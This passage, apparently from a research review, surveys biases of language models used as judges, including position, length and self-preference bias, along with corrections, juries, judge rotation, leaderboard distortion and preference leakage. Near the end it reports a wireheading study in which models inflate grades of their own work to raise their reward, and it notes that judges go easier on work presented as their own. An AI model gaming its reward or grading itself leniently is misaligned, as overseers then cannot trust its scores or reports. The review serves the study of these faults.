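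- **The combined method** uses the rubric and the analysis together, in both orders.

Swapping and the combined method need two calls per pair, and the others need one. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label on 400 MT-Bench pairs, with ties included:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Swapping | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
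| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

In five of the 20 comparisons with the plain prompt, agreement improved with a p-value below 0.05: the combined method for Claude, Flash and Llama, step-by-step analysis for Claude, and swapping for Flash. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach that level by chance, so Soumik also corrected for multiple tests. Soumik reports in some places that two improvements survive the correction and in others that three do; the count depends on the test used. The combined method's gains for Claude and Flash survive under both tests. The step-by-step gain for Claude survives in a regression (p = 0.0009) but narrowly fails in a simpler paired test (p = 0.004).

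No correction clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. With 400 pairs, the comparison could reliably detect only gains of about 4 or 5 points or more, so smaller gains remain possible.

Flash with the combined method had the highest agreement, at about $0.001 per verdict, compared with about $0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method. Soumik concludes that a cheaper model with the right correction can outperform the strongest judges. But Flash's 1.5-point lead over Claude is well within the margin of error, so it is safer to conclude that Flash did about as well for a fifteenth of the price.

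On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer always fails to follow the instruction, the results look very different:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Swapping | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
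| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |

Swapping lowered the accuracy of all five judges, and Soumik advises against it for tasks like this. But the drop comes mostly from how ties are scored. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 70% of pairs, wrong in both on 10%, and gives contradictory verdicts on 20%. Its accuracy with a single order is about 80%. Swapping turns the contradictory verdicts into ties, which are always wrong on LLMBar, so accuracy falls to 70%. The judge is no worse than before, and with half credit for ties its score would still be 80%. On tasks where one answer is always right, averaging probabilities or sending the contradictory pairs to another judge makes more sense than no longer checking both orders.

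The same rule helps on MT-Bench, because 24% of the human labels there are ties. Flash declared a tie on 4% of pairs with the plain prompt, 13% with swapping and 16% with the combined method, so some of its added agreement may come from matching ties more often. This can't explain Claude's improvement, because Claude's ties fell from 24% of pairs with the plain prompt to 12% with the combined method.

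### Agreement can improve while a bias gets worse

Soumik also repeated the padding test with the corrections in place. Positive scores again mean a preference for the longer version.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 |

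Four of the five scores moved toward longer answers. With only 50 pairs, most of the individual changes could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the combined method reduces verbosity bias. Soumik found no strategy that reduced it for every judge. A rubric with criteria for completeness and depth may even encourage a judge to reward extra text. For leaderboard win rates, the regression that Dubois and colleagues use to control for length is still the better-tested remedy.

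Corrections worked somewhat better on formatting preferences. Step-by-step analysis lowered Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but the combined method raised Claude's to 0.73. Converting all answers to plain text before judging would remove this bias, but also formatting that readers may find useful.

### Does reasoning reduce self-preference?

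Step-by-step analysis gave Claude Sonnet 4 the largest gain in the LLMBar table, 13 points. A judge that works through a problem also has a chance to find its own mistake, and Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, in which the judge also evaluates another model's wrong answer, and found only limited evidence of this reduction.

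Both results can be right. Suppose that without reasoning a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 45% of the time. If reasoning makes it better at the task, the rates might fall to 40% and 25%. Its harmful self-preference would drop by 20 points, but it would still favor its own wrong answers over other models' by 15 points. The judge would be better but no more neutral, which is still useful to someone who only wants fewer wrong verdicts.

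The test is limited because Roytburg and colleagues used ordinary chat models and told them to reason step by step. Newer models learn to reason at length during training, and their reasoning may work differently.

When both answers are about equally good, a judge has no mistake to find by reasoning. Yang and colleagues asked four judges to explain their reasoning before comparing their own answers with equally good ones, and self-preference rose slightly in some cases.

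More reasoning does not always make a judge more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models check 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the known solutions. The models were right 96.5% of the time with their default reasoning effort and 96.4% with low effort. The prompt included the solution, so the judges didn't have to work it out, and the result may not carry over to tasks where they do.

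The wording of the instructions had a larger effect in that study, but mainly on which kind of error the judges made. With a minimal prompt, 81% of their errors were accepting a wrong answer. With a long prompt containing rules and examples, 52% were, and the rest were rejecting a correct one. Accuracy hardly changed (96.6% and 96.0%), so it would not have revealed this shift. Anyone who adds a detailed rubric to remove a bias should therefore check both kinds of error.

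### A separate verdict on each criterion

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy for self-preference. The judge compares two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and must choose A or B on each. The answer chosen on at least three of the five criteria wins. The idea is that a familiar style can sway a general impression more easily than five specific judgments. The judge sees each pair in both orders, as before.

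The researchers tried this on four of the models that had favored themselves most in their experiment with equally good answers: LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Gemma 3. Self-preference fell for all four, by an average of 31.5%. Much of that came from LongCat, whose score fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9. The average reduction for the other three was only about 10% if the 31.5% is the fall in the average score, or about 19% if it is the average of the four percentages.

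The judges recognized clearly better answers about as well as before, which suggests that the method didn't simply make them worse judges. But it could have made them less consistent on close pairs. Yang and colleagues count only the pairs on which a judge picks its own answer in both orders, so a judge that changes its pick more often when the order is swapped can get a lower self-preference score without becoming fairer.

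The method needs only a new prompt, so it works with any model, including those available only through an API. Generating five verdicts costs more than generating a single letter. The method's effect on a judge such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which favored other models' answers in the same experiment, is also unclear, because all four judges used to test the method favored their own.

### Training and steering a judge

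Developers can also change the judge itself. The training by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, made judges less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Training on chosen examples requires access to the model and verdicts known to be correct, and biases that the examples don't cover may remain.

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model with adjusting it while it runs. Llama 3.1 8B judged its own summaries of news articles against summaries by GPT-3.5. The reference label was the majority verdict of three uninvolved models, and the researchers left out pairs where the order of the summaries changed the verdict.

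They used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the model's internal activations at one layer, and built them in two ways. The first is to record the activations when the judge votes fairly and when it wrongly votes for its own summary, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the difference should push the judge toward fair votes. The second is to search for a vector that makes the desired verdict more likely on a few examples. They built both kinds from prompts that hid who wrote the summaries and from prompts that told the judge which one was its own.

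For comparison, they trained the judge with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred outputs more likely than rejected ones.

Three of the four steering vectors corrected 97% of the judge's undeserved votes for itself, and DPO corrected 49%. A good correction must also leave correct verdicts unchanged. The last column below applies the published rates to an invented set of 100 pairs. Before correction, the judge is right on 70 pairs, voting for its own summary in 40 and the other summary in 30, and wrongly votes for its own in the remaining 30.

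| Correction | Undeserved votes for itself corrected | Deserved votes for itself overturned | Correct votes for the other summary overturned | Correct verdicts afterward, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% | 78 |
| Searched vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 65 |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 57 |
| Averaged vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% | 56 |
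| Searched vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% | 21 |

Only DPO improves the judge. The averaged vectors mostly make it reject its own answer, whether or not that answer is better. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors are unstable on correct verdicts, and suggest that deserved and undeserved self-preference don't correspond to a single direction in the model's activations. A different mix of pairs would change the last column, and steering would look better for a judge whose own answer was almost never the better one.

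A prompt that reminded the judge of the bias corrected none of the undeserved votes and, according to the published figures, overturned every deserved one. This combination is so odd that it may be a reporting error.

These results come from one small judge and one kind of task, but they show that a large drop in undeserved self-preference does not prove that the judge has improved.

### Why more votes add little

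A jury combines several verdicts, either from different models or from one model that judges the same pair repeatedly. If each vote is correct 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three votes is correct 78% of the time, and a majority of five is correct 84% of the time. But a judge that gets a pair wrong once will probably get it wrong again, so repeated votes from the same judge are likely to improve accuracy by less than these figures suggest.

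The audit *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* describes this with a beta-binomial model. Each pair has its own probability $q$ that a vote on it is correct, close to 1 for easy pairs and close to 0 for deceptive ones. Across pairs, $q$ follows a beta distribution:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy of a single vote and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same pair. When $\rho$ is near 0, $q$ is about the same for every pair and the votes are nearly independent. As $\rho$ approaches 1, $q$ gets close to 0 or 1 for almost every pair, so the votes on a pair almost always agree and extra votes add little. With three votes, the chance of a correct majority is the average of $3q^2 - 2q^3$ over all pairs.

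With $p = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.7$, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Votes | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 70.8% |

Tripling the cost improves the result by less than half a percentage point. Adding more votes cannot fix the pairs that the judge usually gets wrong.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic. On LLMBar, repeated votes by the MiniMax judges had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, and those by the Qwen 3 judges had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. The beta-binomial model predicted the juries' accuracy on LLMBar with a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for a model that assumed independent votes.

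The smallest Qwen judge was correct on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Those differences are within the margin of error. If the votes had been independent, using five would have lowered accuracy to about 43%, because a majority vote amplifies the more common answer and this judge was wrong more often than right.

Taking repeated votes from the same judge is an especially poor way to remove bias. It averages out random variation, but a judge that favors the first or the longer answer does so in every vote. Alternating the order of the answers between votes would at least cancel the position bias.

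Using different models helps, but the mixed juries in the audit also did worse than they would have if their models' errors were independent. Models with similar training data can choose the same attractive wrong answer, and the models in these juries all received the same prompt. Even so, according to Vaugrante and Hagendorff's summary, *Replacing Judges with Juries* found that a panel of smaller, more diverse models matched human verdicts better than a single judge, showed less self-preference and cost much less.

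Debate between judges looked more promising in the audit, but its benefit is doubtful. When pairs of judges debated for up to three rounds, weak judges paired with strong ones improved by 24 to 32 percentage points. The best reported result was 89.7%, from Qwen 3 4B and GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate may only have led the weak judge to adopt the strong one's verdicts. The software also counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for A, without recording how often this happened, so some of the improvement could come from correcting those errors.

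### Rotating the judges

When judges score answers separately, some are stricter than others. A single strict judge lowers every score, and adding questions doesn't help because the judge is just as strict on each one. Having several judges score every answer fixes this but multiplies the cost. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns the judges in rotation, so each scores an equal share of the answers.

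Suppose there are $n$ questions, a panel of $K$ judges, and enough money for $B$ judge calls per question. Let $\sigma_\beta^2$ be the variance between different answers by the same model to the same question, $\sigma_\gamma^2$ the variance in how strict the judges are, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the remaining random variance. Leaving out the differences between questions, which are the same for every method, the variance of a model's average score is:

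| Method | Variance of the average score | Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, five judges |
|---|---|---|
| All judges score each answer | $(K\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/(nB)$ | $2.82/(nB)$ |
| A random judge scores each answer | $(\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/(nB)$ | $2.70/(nB)$ |
| Judges take turns | $(\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/(nB)$ | $1.75/(nB)$ |

Rotating the judges across answers cancels out their differences in strictness, which removes $\sigma_\gamma^2$. Having every judge score the same answer also removes it, but uses five calls on one answer when scoring five different answers would measure the model better. For strong models that answer almost the same way every time, $\sigma_\beta^2$ is close to zero, and the two methods are equally good.

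Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench with five models that both answered the questions and judged the answers. They took the ranking by the full panel, with all judges and all answers, as the reference. Then they drew smaller samples with five judge calls per question and counted how often a different model came first:

| Method | Rank correlation with the full panel | Different model in first place |
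|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.716 | 51% |
| Random judge for each answer | 0.955 | 33% |
| All five judges on each answer | 0.969 | 27% |
| Judges take turns | 0.980 | 20% |

Most of the improvement comes from using more than one judge. Rotating the judges adds a smaller gain and costs no more than using a single judge if they all charge the same price. With one call per question, the judges take turns from question to question, so the total number of calls stays the same. On a test of mental health support, where the models were further apart, a single judge put a different model first in 20% of samples, and the three other methods never did.

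The table shows how well each method reproduces the panel's opinion, not how often that opinion is right, because the panel itself is the reference. Zhu and colleagues note that a bias shared by all the judges stays in the result. For example, if all five rate long answers higher, rotation does not remove that preference.

Self-preference doesn't cancel out either, because it raises the scores of particular answers rather than shifting all scores equally. When five contestants take turns as judges, each model scores a fifth of its own answers, so giving itself one extra point on each raises its average by 0.2. Excluding each model from judging its own answers would avoid this, but the contestants would then face different panels, and their scores would need correcting for differences in strictness. Excluding only the model that wrote the answer may not be enough, since judges in the medical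 rankings by Ansari and colleagues favored a closely related model's answers almost as much as their own.

### How many judges are enough?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured how much extra judges help when they rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on a seven-point scale. They formed groups of two to five judges from ten models, using several prompts and rating scales, and compared each group's average rating with human ratings. Groups of three different models reduced the average deviation by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. Adding a second judge helped most, and judges beyond the third added little.

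The reductions were smaller, 28% and 19%, when the three models shared a prompt and scale, so some of the benefit came from varying these. Varying only the prompt or only the scale generally helped less than varying the model.

These gains are small in absolute terms because the single judges were already close to the human ratings. Single judges were off by an average of 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, so using three improved the ratings by about 0.03 and 0.06 points. The deviation in this study is a general tendency to rate too high or too low, not position bias, verbosity bias or self-preference. For those biases, the number of judges worth using depends on how many share the bias, since three judges that all favor longer answers are no fairer than one.

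### Checking a judge before use

Norman and colleagues turned the results of their 21-judge comparison into a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol". Their study tested agreement with reference labels, consistency over repeated runs, and bias. Those tests, together with the audit's advice on what to report, suggest a practical procedure:

1. **Use pairs from the intended task.** Results on one test set don't carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.
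2. **Report Cohen's kappa and the label counts** alongside raw agreement, and state how ties count.
3. **Repeat each judgment** three to five times without changing anything, to find out how much the verdicts vary by chance.
4. **Swap the answers** and report both the flip rate and the aggregate bias. The changes that also occur on repetition are not position bias.
5. **Pad some answers** with harmless text that adds no content, and count how often the verdict moves toward the padded version. This replaces the length correlation that Norman and colleagues used.
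6. **Log unreadable verdicts** and what the software does with them. A program that records them as "A" creates a position bias that the model doesn't have.

With 200 pairs, a flip rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Judging each pair three times in each order would cost about $0.60 with Gemini 2.5 Flash or $9 with Claude Sonnet 4, at the prices in Soumik's study. Human reference labels would cost more. The checks should be repeated whenever the judge model or the prompt changes, since either change can reverse the direction of a bias.

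None of these checks tests for self-preference. The bias test by Norman and colleagues covers only position and length. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the models it compares. Where that isn't possible, the control by Roytburg and colleagues is the best available test. It needs many more questions than the other checks because it uses only those the judge answered incorrectly. If a judge answers 95% of 200 questions correctly, only ten remain, too few to detect even a 20-point bias.

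## What do biased judges do to rankings and to the models trained on their verdicts?

Position bias rarely changes a ranking if the answers appear in random order, because every model gets the favored position about equally often. A preference for long answers or for a particular author doesn't average out, because it consistently helps the same models. These preferences can also affect training, because a model trained on a judge's answers or verdicts may become one that the judge prefers.

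### Which biases cancel out

Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions, and A's answer is better on 520 of them. A judge with position bias picks whichever answer comes first on 200 of the pairs and judges the other 800 correctly. If the answers are shown in random order, A and B each win about 100 of those 200. A also wins about 416 of the other 800, so it still ranks first, but by about 516 to 484 instead of 520 to 480.

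Now suppose B is the judge. It has no position bias, but it picks its own answer on 6% of the pairs that A should win. This moves 31 wins from A to B, so B leads 511 to 489.

Asking more questions makes this worse. A lead of 22 in 1,000 could easily be chance, so a careful reader would call the models tied. With 10,000 questions, B would win by about 5,112 to 4,888, a statistically significant lead for the wrong model.

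Each win that a biased judge moves from one model to the other changes the lead by two, so moving just over half the lead is enough to reverse the order. Many leaderboard leads are small. Awuni and colleagues found that answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of the same model family than from other judges. That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, where the median gap was 1.09 points. They offer this only as a comparison of scale and did not rerank the leaderboard. The same-family advantage remained after they corrected for answer order, although the judges changed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

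A judge's general strictness also cancels out if the same judge scores every model, but not if each model grades its own work. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of 11 models that handle images as well as text, had every model grade its own conversations and every other model's. The strictest judge gave an average score of 0.404 and the most lenient 0.720, so a model grading itself could gain far more from leniency than from being slightly better at the task. Even after correction for strictness and the quality of the work, all 11 models favored themselves, by an average of 2.6 points out of 100. The weakest model gained the most, 12.9 points, so self-grading made the bottom of the ranking look better than it was.

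### Rankings under different judges

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether a ranking depends on the judge. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with a vote from the user who had asked the question, and had five recent models judge them in both orders. They then ranked the nine competing models once by the votes and once by each judge's verdicts.

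Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Nine models form 36 pairs, and each pair in the wrong order lowers tau by 1/18. The last three columns show how many points more (or less) support each judge gave to a company's models than the voters did:

| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs in a different order | Anthropic models | Google models | OpenAI models |
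|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |

The voters put Claude Opus 4 in seventh place. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 put it fourth.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favored Google's models even more strongly, yet it almost reproduced the voters' ranking. A bias changes the order of two models only when it favors the weaker one. The voters' top four models all came from Google and OpenAI, so extra support for those companies mostly widened existing leads.

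Flash-Lite's extra support for Google may come from consistency rather than favoritism. Single votes are noisy, which pulls the voters' win rates toward 50%, so a more consistent judge with the same taste will give the best models higher win rates than the voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows almost the same pattern, though it isn't a Google model. Noise can't explain why Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 favored Anthropic models, which the voters had ranked in the last three places. But GPT-6 Luna favored them even more, so the preference isn't limited to Claude judges.

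Collecting more verdicts did not make these judges agree more with the voters. Han and Kim drew samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts on the 23 pairs of models where the voters' preference was clearest. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' winner with 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. Sonnet 5.5 did not reliably pick the winner at any sample size on 6 pairs, and the same was true of Opus 5.5 on 8 pairs and Luna on 16.

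A second judge from another company was only a partial check. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs, and half of them were wrong. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Haiku also reached, seven of the remaining eight were right, but 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong.

The votes record what users liked, so we can't tell from them whether the Claude judges overrated Claude Opus 4 or noticed strengths that users missed. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. Arena (2026), the company that runs Chatbot Arena, reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This figure needs the same caution because it also compares judges with people's preferences. According to Han and Kim's summary of Arena's analysis,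 even when all 12 judges chose the same answer, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time.

Other studies also found that the winner depends on the judge. In the MT-Bench experiment by Zhu and colleagues, three different models came first, depending on which of the five judges was used. Qwen tied for first in its own verdicts but came last in the panel's. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings that ten judges gave themselves on Arena-Hard with the ratings they received from the others. GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher than the others did, and GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower.

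Averaging scores over a panel of judges does not always settle which model ranks first. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored nine models on 178 requests from users of a scientific assistant. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, although two of the judges put Claude Opus 5 first.

Some rankings barely change. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found signs that individual judges favored models from their own family, but correcting for this left the order of the models much the same. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two judges scored four models' descriptions of how parts of a neural network work. Both put GPT-5.4 third and Qwen last, far behind the others. They disagreed only about the order of Claude and Gemini, which were 0.01 apart with either judge. The simple example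 also predicts reversals when gaps are this small.

### When the judge also writes the test

A model can gain an advantage when it both writes the questions and grades the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested this with translation into English from four languages for which models have little training data, including Bemba and Aymara. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in these languages, and all three translated them. The model that wrote each text then graded its translations.

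Lower numbers are better in this table of average ranks:

| Model | Rank on its own test | Average rank on the other two models' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.22 | 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.12 | 1.67 |

Every model came first on its own test, including Claude Opus 4, which the other two ranked lowest on average.

Part of the advantage came from the texts. Models still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on their own texts when an independent translation metric graded the translations, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 places when the model was also the grader. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that models rely on a few characteristic patterns in languages they know poorly, and that they find these patterns easier to translate. About 22% of Gemini's texts were so repetitive that the researchers classed them as degenerate.

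### Preference leakage

Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that a judge can favor such a "student" model if the judge or a related model wrote the training answers. A judge may therefore be biased even if it wrote none of the answers being compared.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained three copies of Mistral 7B and three of Qwen2.5 14B as students, with one copy of each learning from each set of answers. They used versions without chat training, so the students had not already learned from other models' chat answers. Finally, the three large models judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

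The preference leakage score compares two judges. Let $p$ be the share of comparisons that GPT-4o's student wins against Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge, and $q$ the share it wins when Gemini is the judge. If there are no ties, the published formula simplifies to

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p-q}{p+q} + \frac{p-q}{2-p-q}\right).$$

If GPT-4o's student wins 62% of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 38% with Gemini, the score is 24%. These are the averages over the two benchmarks:

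| Judges, each with its own student | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score can't show which of the two judges is biased, because both of its terms depend on the same difference, $p - q$. All the high scores involve Gemini. Gemini may have been the only judge that favored its own student, or GPT-4o and Llama may have had such similar preferences that each favored the other's student as much as its own.

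Li and colleagues also varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship to the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, then answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, then answered different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation (such as GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
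| Same family, older generation (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers. But a small classifier trained to do so identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82% of the time, so each student had picked up recognizable habits from its teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove differences in style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. This fits the idea that judges favor familiar text without recognizing its source.

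Evidence from public leaderboards is thin. Li and colleagues count three Vicuna models as students of GPT-4. These models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on the leaderboard based on human votes. But the comparison covers only three models, the difference is small, and the two leaderboards use different questions.

Telling the judge about the bias did not help. In a test with human labels, the most effective correction adjusted the judge's scores using a separate set of examples, which reduced the gap between errors in favor of GPT-4's students and errors against them from 17.8 points to 7.3.

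### The training loop

Judges could strengthen a bias over several generations of models in this way:

1. People or a judge model choose between answers, and their choices favor some trait, such as length.
2. A reward model learns from these choices and gives higher scores to answers with the trait.
3. A chatbot trains to get higher scores, and its answers show more of the trait.
4. The chatbot, or another model trained on its answers, becomes the next judge and favors the trait as well.

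**From choices to rewards.** Reward models have length biases. In *One Bias After Another*, the older DeBERTa model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with answer length on a general test set. Some of this may be because the longer answers were better, but the model also favored long solutions in the math test described earlier. The four newer models penalized length in that test, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when selecting training data to prevent a preference for long answers. A reward model therefore doesn't always learn the bias in people's choices, and can even learn the opposite one.

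The study, published in March 2026, proposes a repair that doesn't require retraining. The researchers record the reward model's activations for long and short correct answers to the same questions. As with the averaged steering vectors described earlier, the difference between the two groups' averages gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, which they scale to length 1. Before the model scores a new answer, they remove the part of its activations $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along this direction:

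$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

For example, if $\mathbf{h} = (2, 1)$ and $\mathbf{p} = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h} = 2$ and the result is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Its component along $\mathbf{p}$ is zero, so the model can no longer use that direction to reward or punish length.

The repair lowered DeBERTa's correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07. Across all five reward models, average accuracy on the general test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method worked less well for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Removing the sycophancy direction also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right.

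The same study also had a reward model pick the best of 64 answers to each question. With the repair, its scores depended less on length, and the accuracy of the chosen math solutions rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. This shows the bias can affect which answers get selected. The researchers did not test whether a chatbot trained with these reward models would pick up their biases.

Li and colleagues came closer to testing this. They first trained Mistral on text written by people, then had it write two answers to each prompt. They trained it to prefer whichever answer GPT-4o or Gemini judged better. The resulting models had a leakage score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for models trained on the judges' own answers. So training on verdicts alone can move a model toward a judge's preferences, though in this experiment it had much less effect than training on the judge's answers. The score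 doesn't show which traits increased.

The clearest evidence that training can teach a model to exploit its grader comes from models that set their own rewards. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and write one-sentence news summaries. "Wireheading" means tampering with the measurement of success instead of doing the task better.

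One study compared three setups. In the first, the model received its true score as the reward. In the second, it also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect. In the third, its own grade was the reward, which gave it an incentive to inflate the grade. If honest work earns at most 0.7 and a model can always give itself 1, inflating the grade earns at least 0.3 more each time.

When Llama's grades of its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed at about 0.05. When the true score set the reward, the true score reached about 0.20. Llama's self-grades exceeded its true scores by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so control over the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. The rest is partly due to the true score itself, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can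 be low for a good summary.

Grade inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral learned to solve 75% of the arithmetic problems while inflating its grades.

This failure is more direct than the loop above because the model changed the grade directly, whereas a chatbot with a separate, fixed judge can only change its answers. Both models were also small, and the researchers tested only three simple tasks.

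The final step, in which a judge's bias passes to the next judge, is mostly an inference. In their inheritance experiment, Li and colleagues trained one model on a judge's answers, then trained another on that model's answers. The second model's leakage score was 19.3% to 22.3%, so the effect shrank slightly, to 82% to 94% of its original size. They kept the original judges throughout and did not test whether the trained models would favor the same traits when used as judges.

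None of these experiments ran the whole loop, in which a model trained on a judge's verdicts becomes the next judge, for several rounds. Researchers who did so could run a second series with the same judge in every round to see how much changing the judge adds. They could measure length by counting words, but would need people or questions with checkable answers to tell whether the longer answers were better.

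Adding text written by people to the training data would probably weaken the loop. When Li and colleagues replaced some of the judge's answers with such text, leakage fell roughly in proportion, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

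## Can biased models be relied on to oversee other models?

Biased models can still help oversee other models, but a low average bias doesn't show that they catch the faults that matter. In several tests from 2026, judges showed little self-preference when they read the work in a fresh conversation, but were much more lenient when it appeared in the conversation as their own. Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, which tests for favoritism can't detect.

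### What overseers do

A judge for a leaderboard picks the better of two answers, while an overseer usually sees one piece of work and decides whether it is acceptable. A lenient judge can still rank two answers correctly, because its leniency helps both, but a lenient overseer lets more faults through.

One oversight task given to models is grading safety tests. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios. In one, a user cites startup experience to get help with a misleading pitch to investors. Claude Opus 4.5 read the transcripts, marked which of the listed good and bad behaviors had occurred, and gave scores from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

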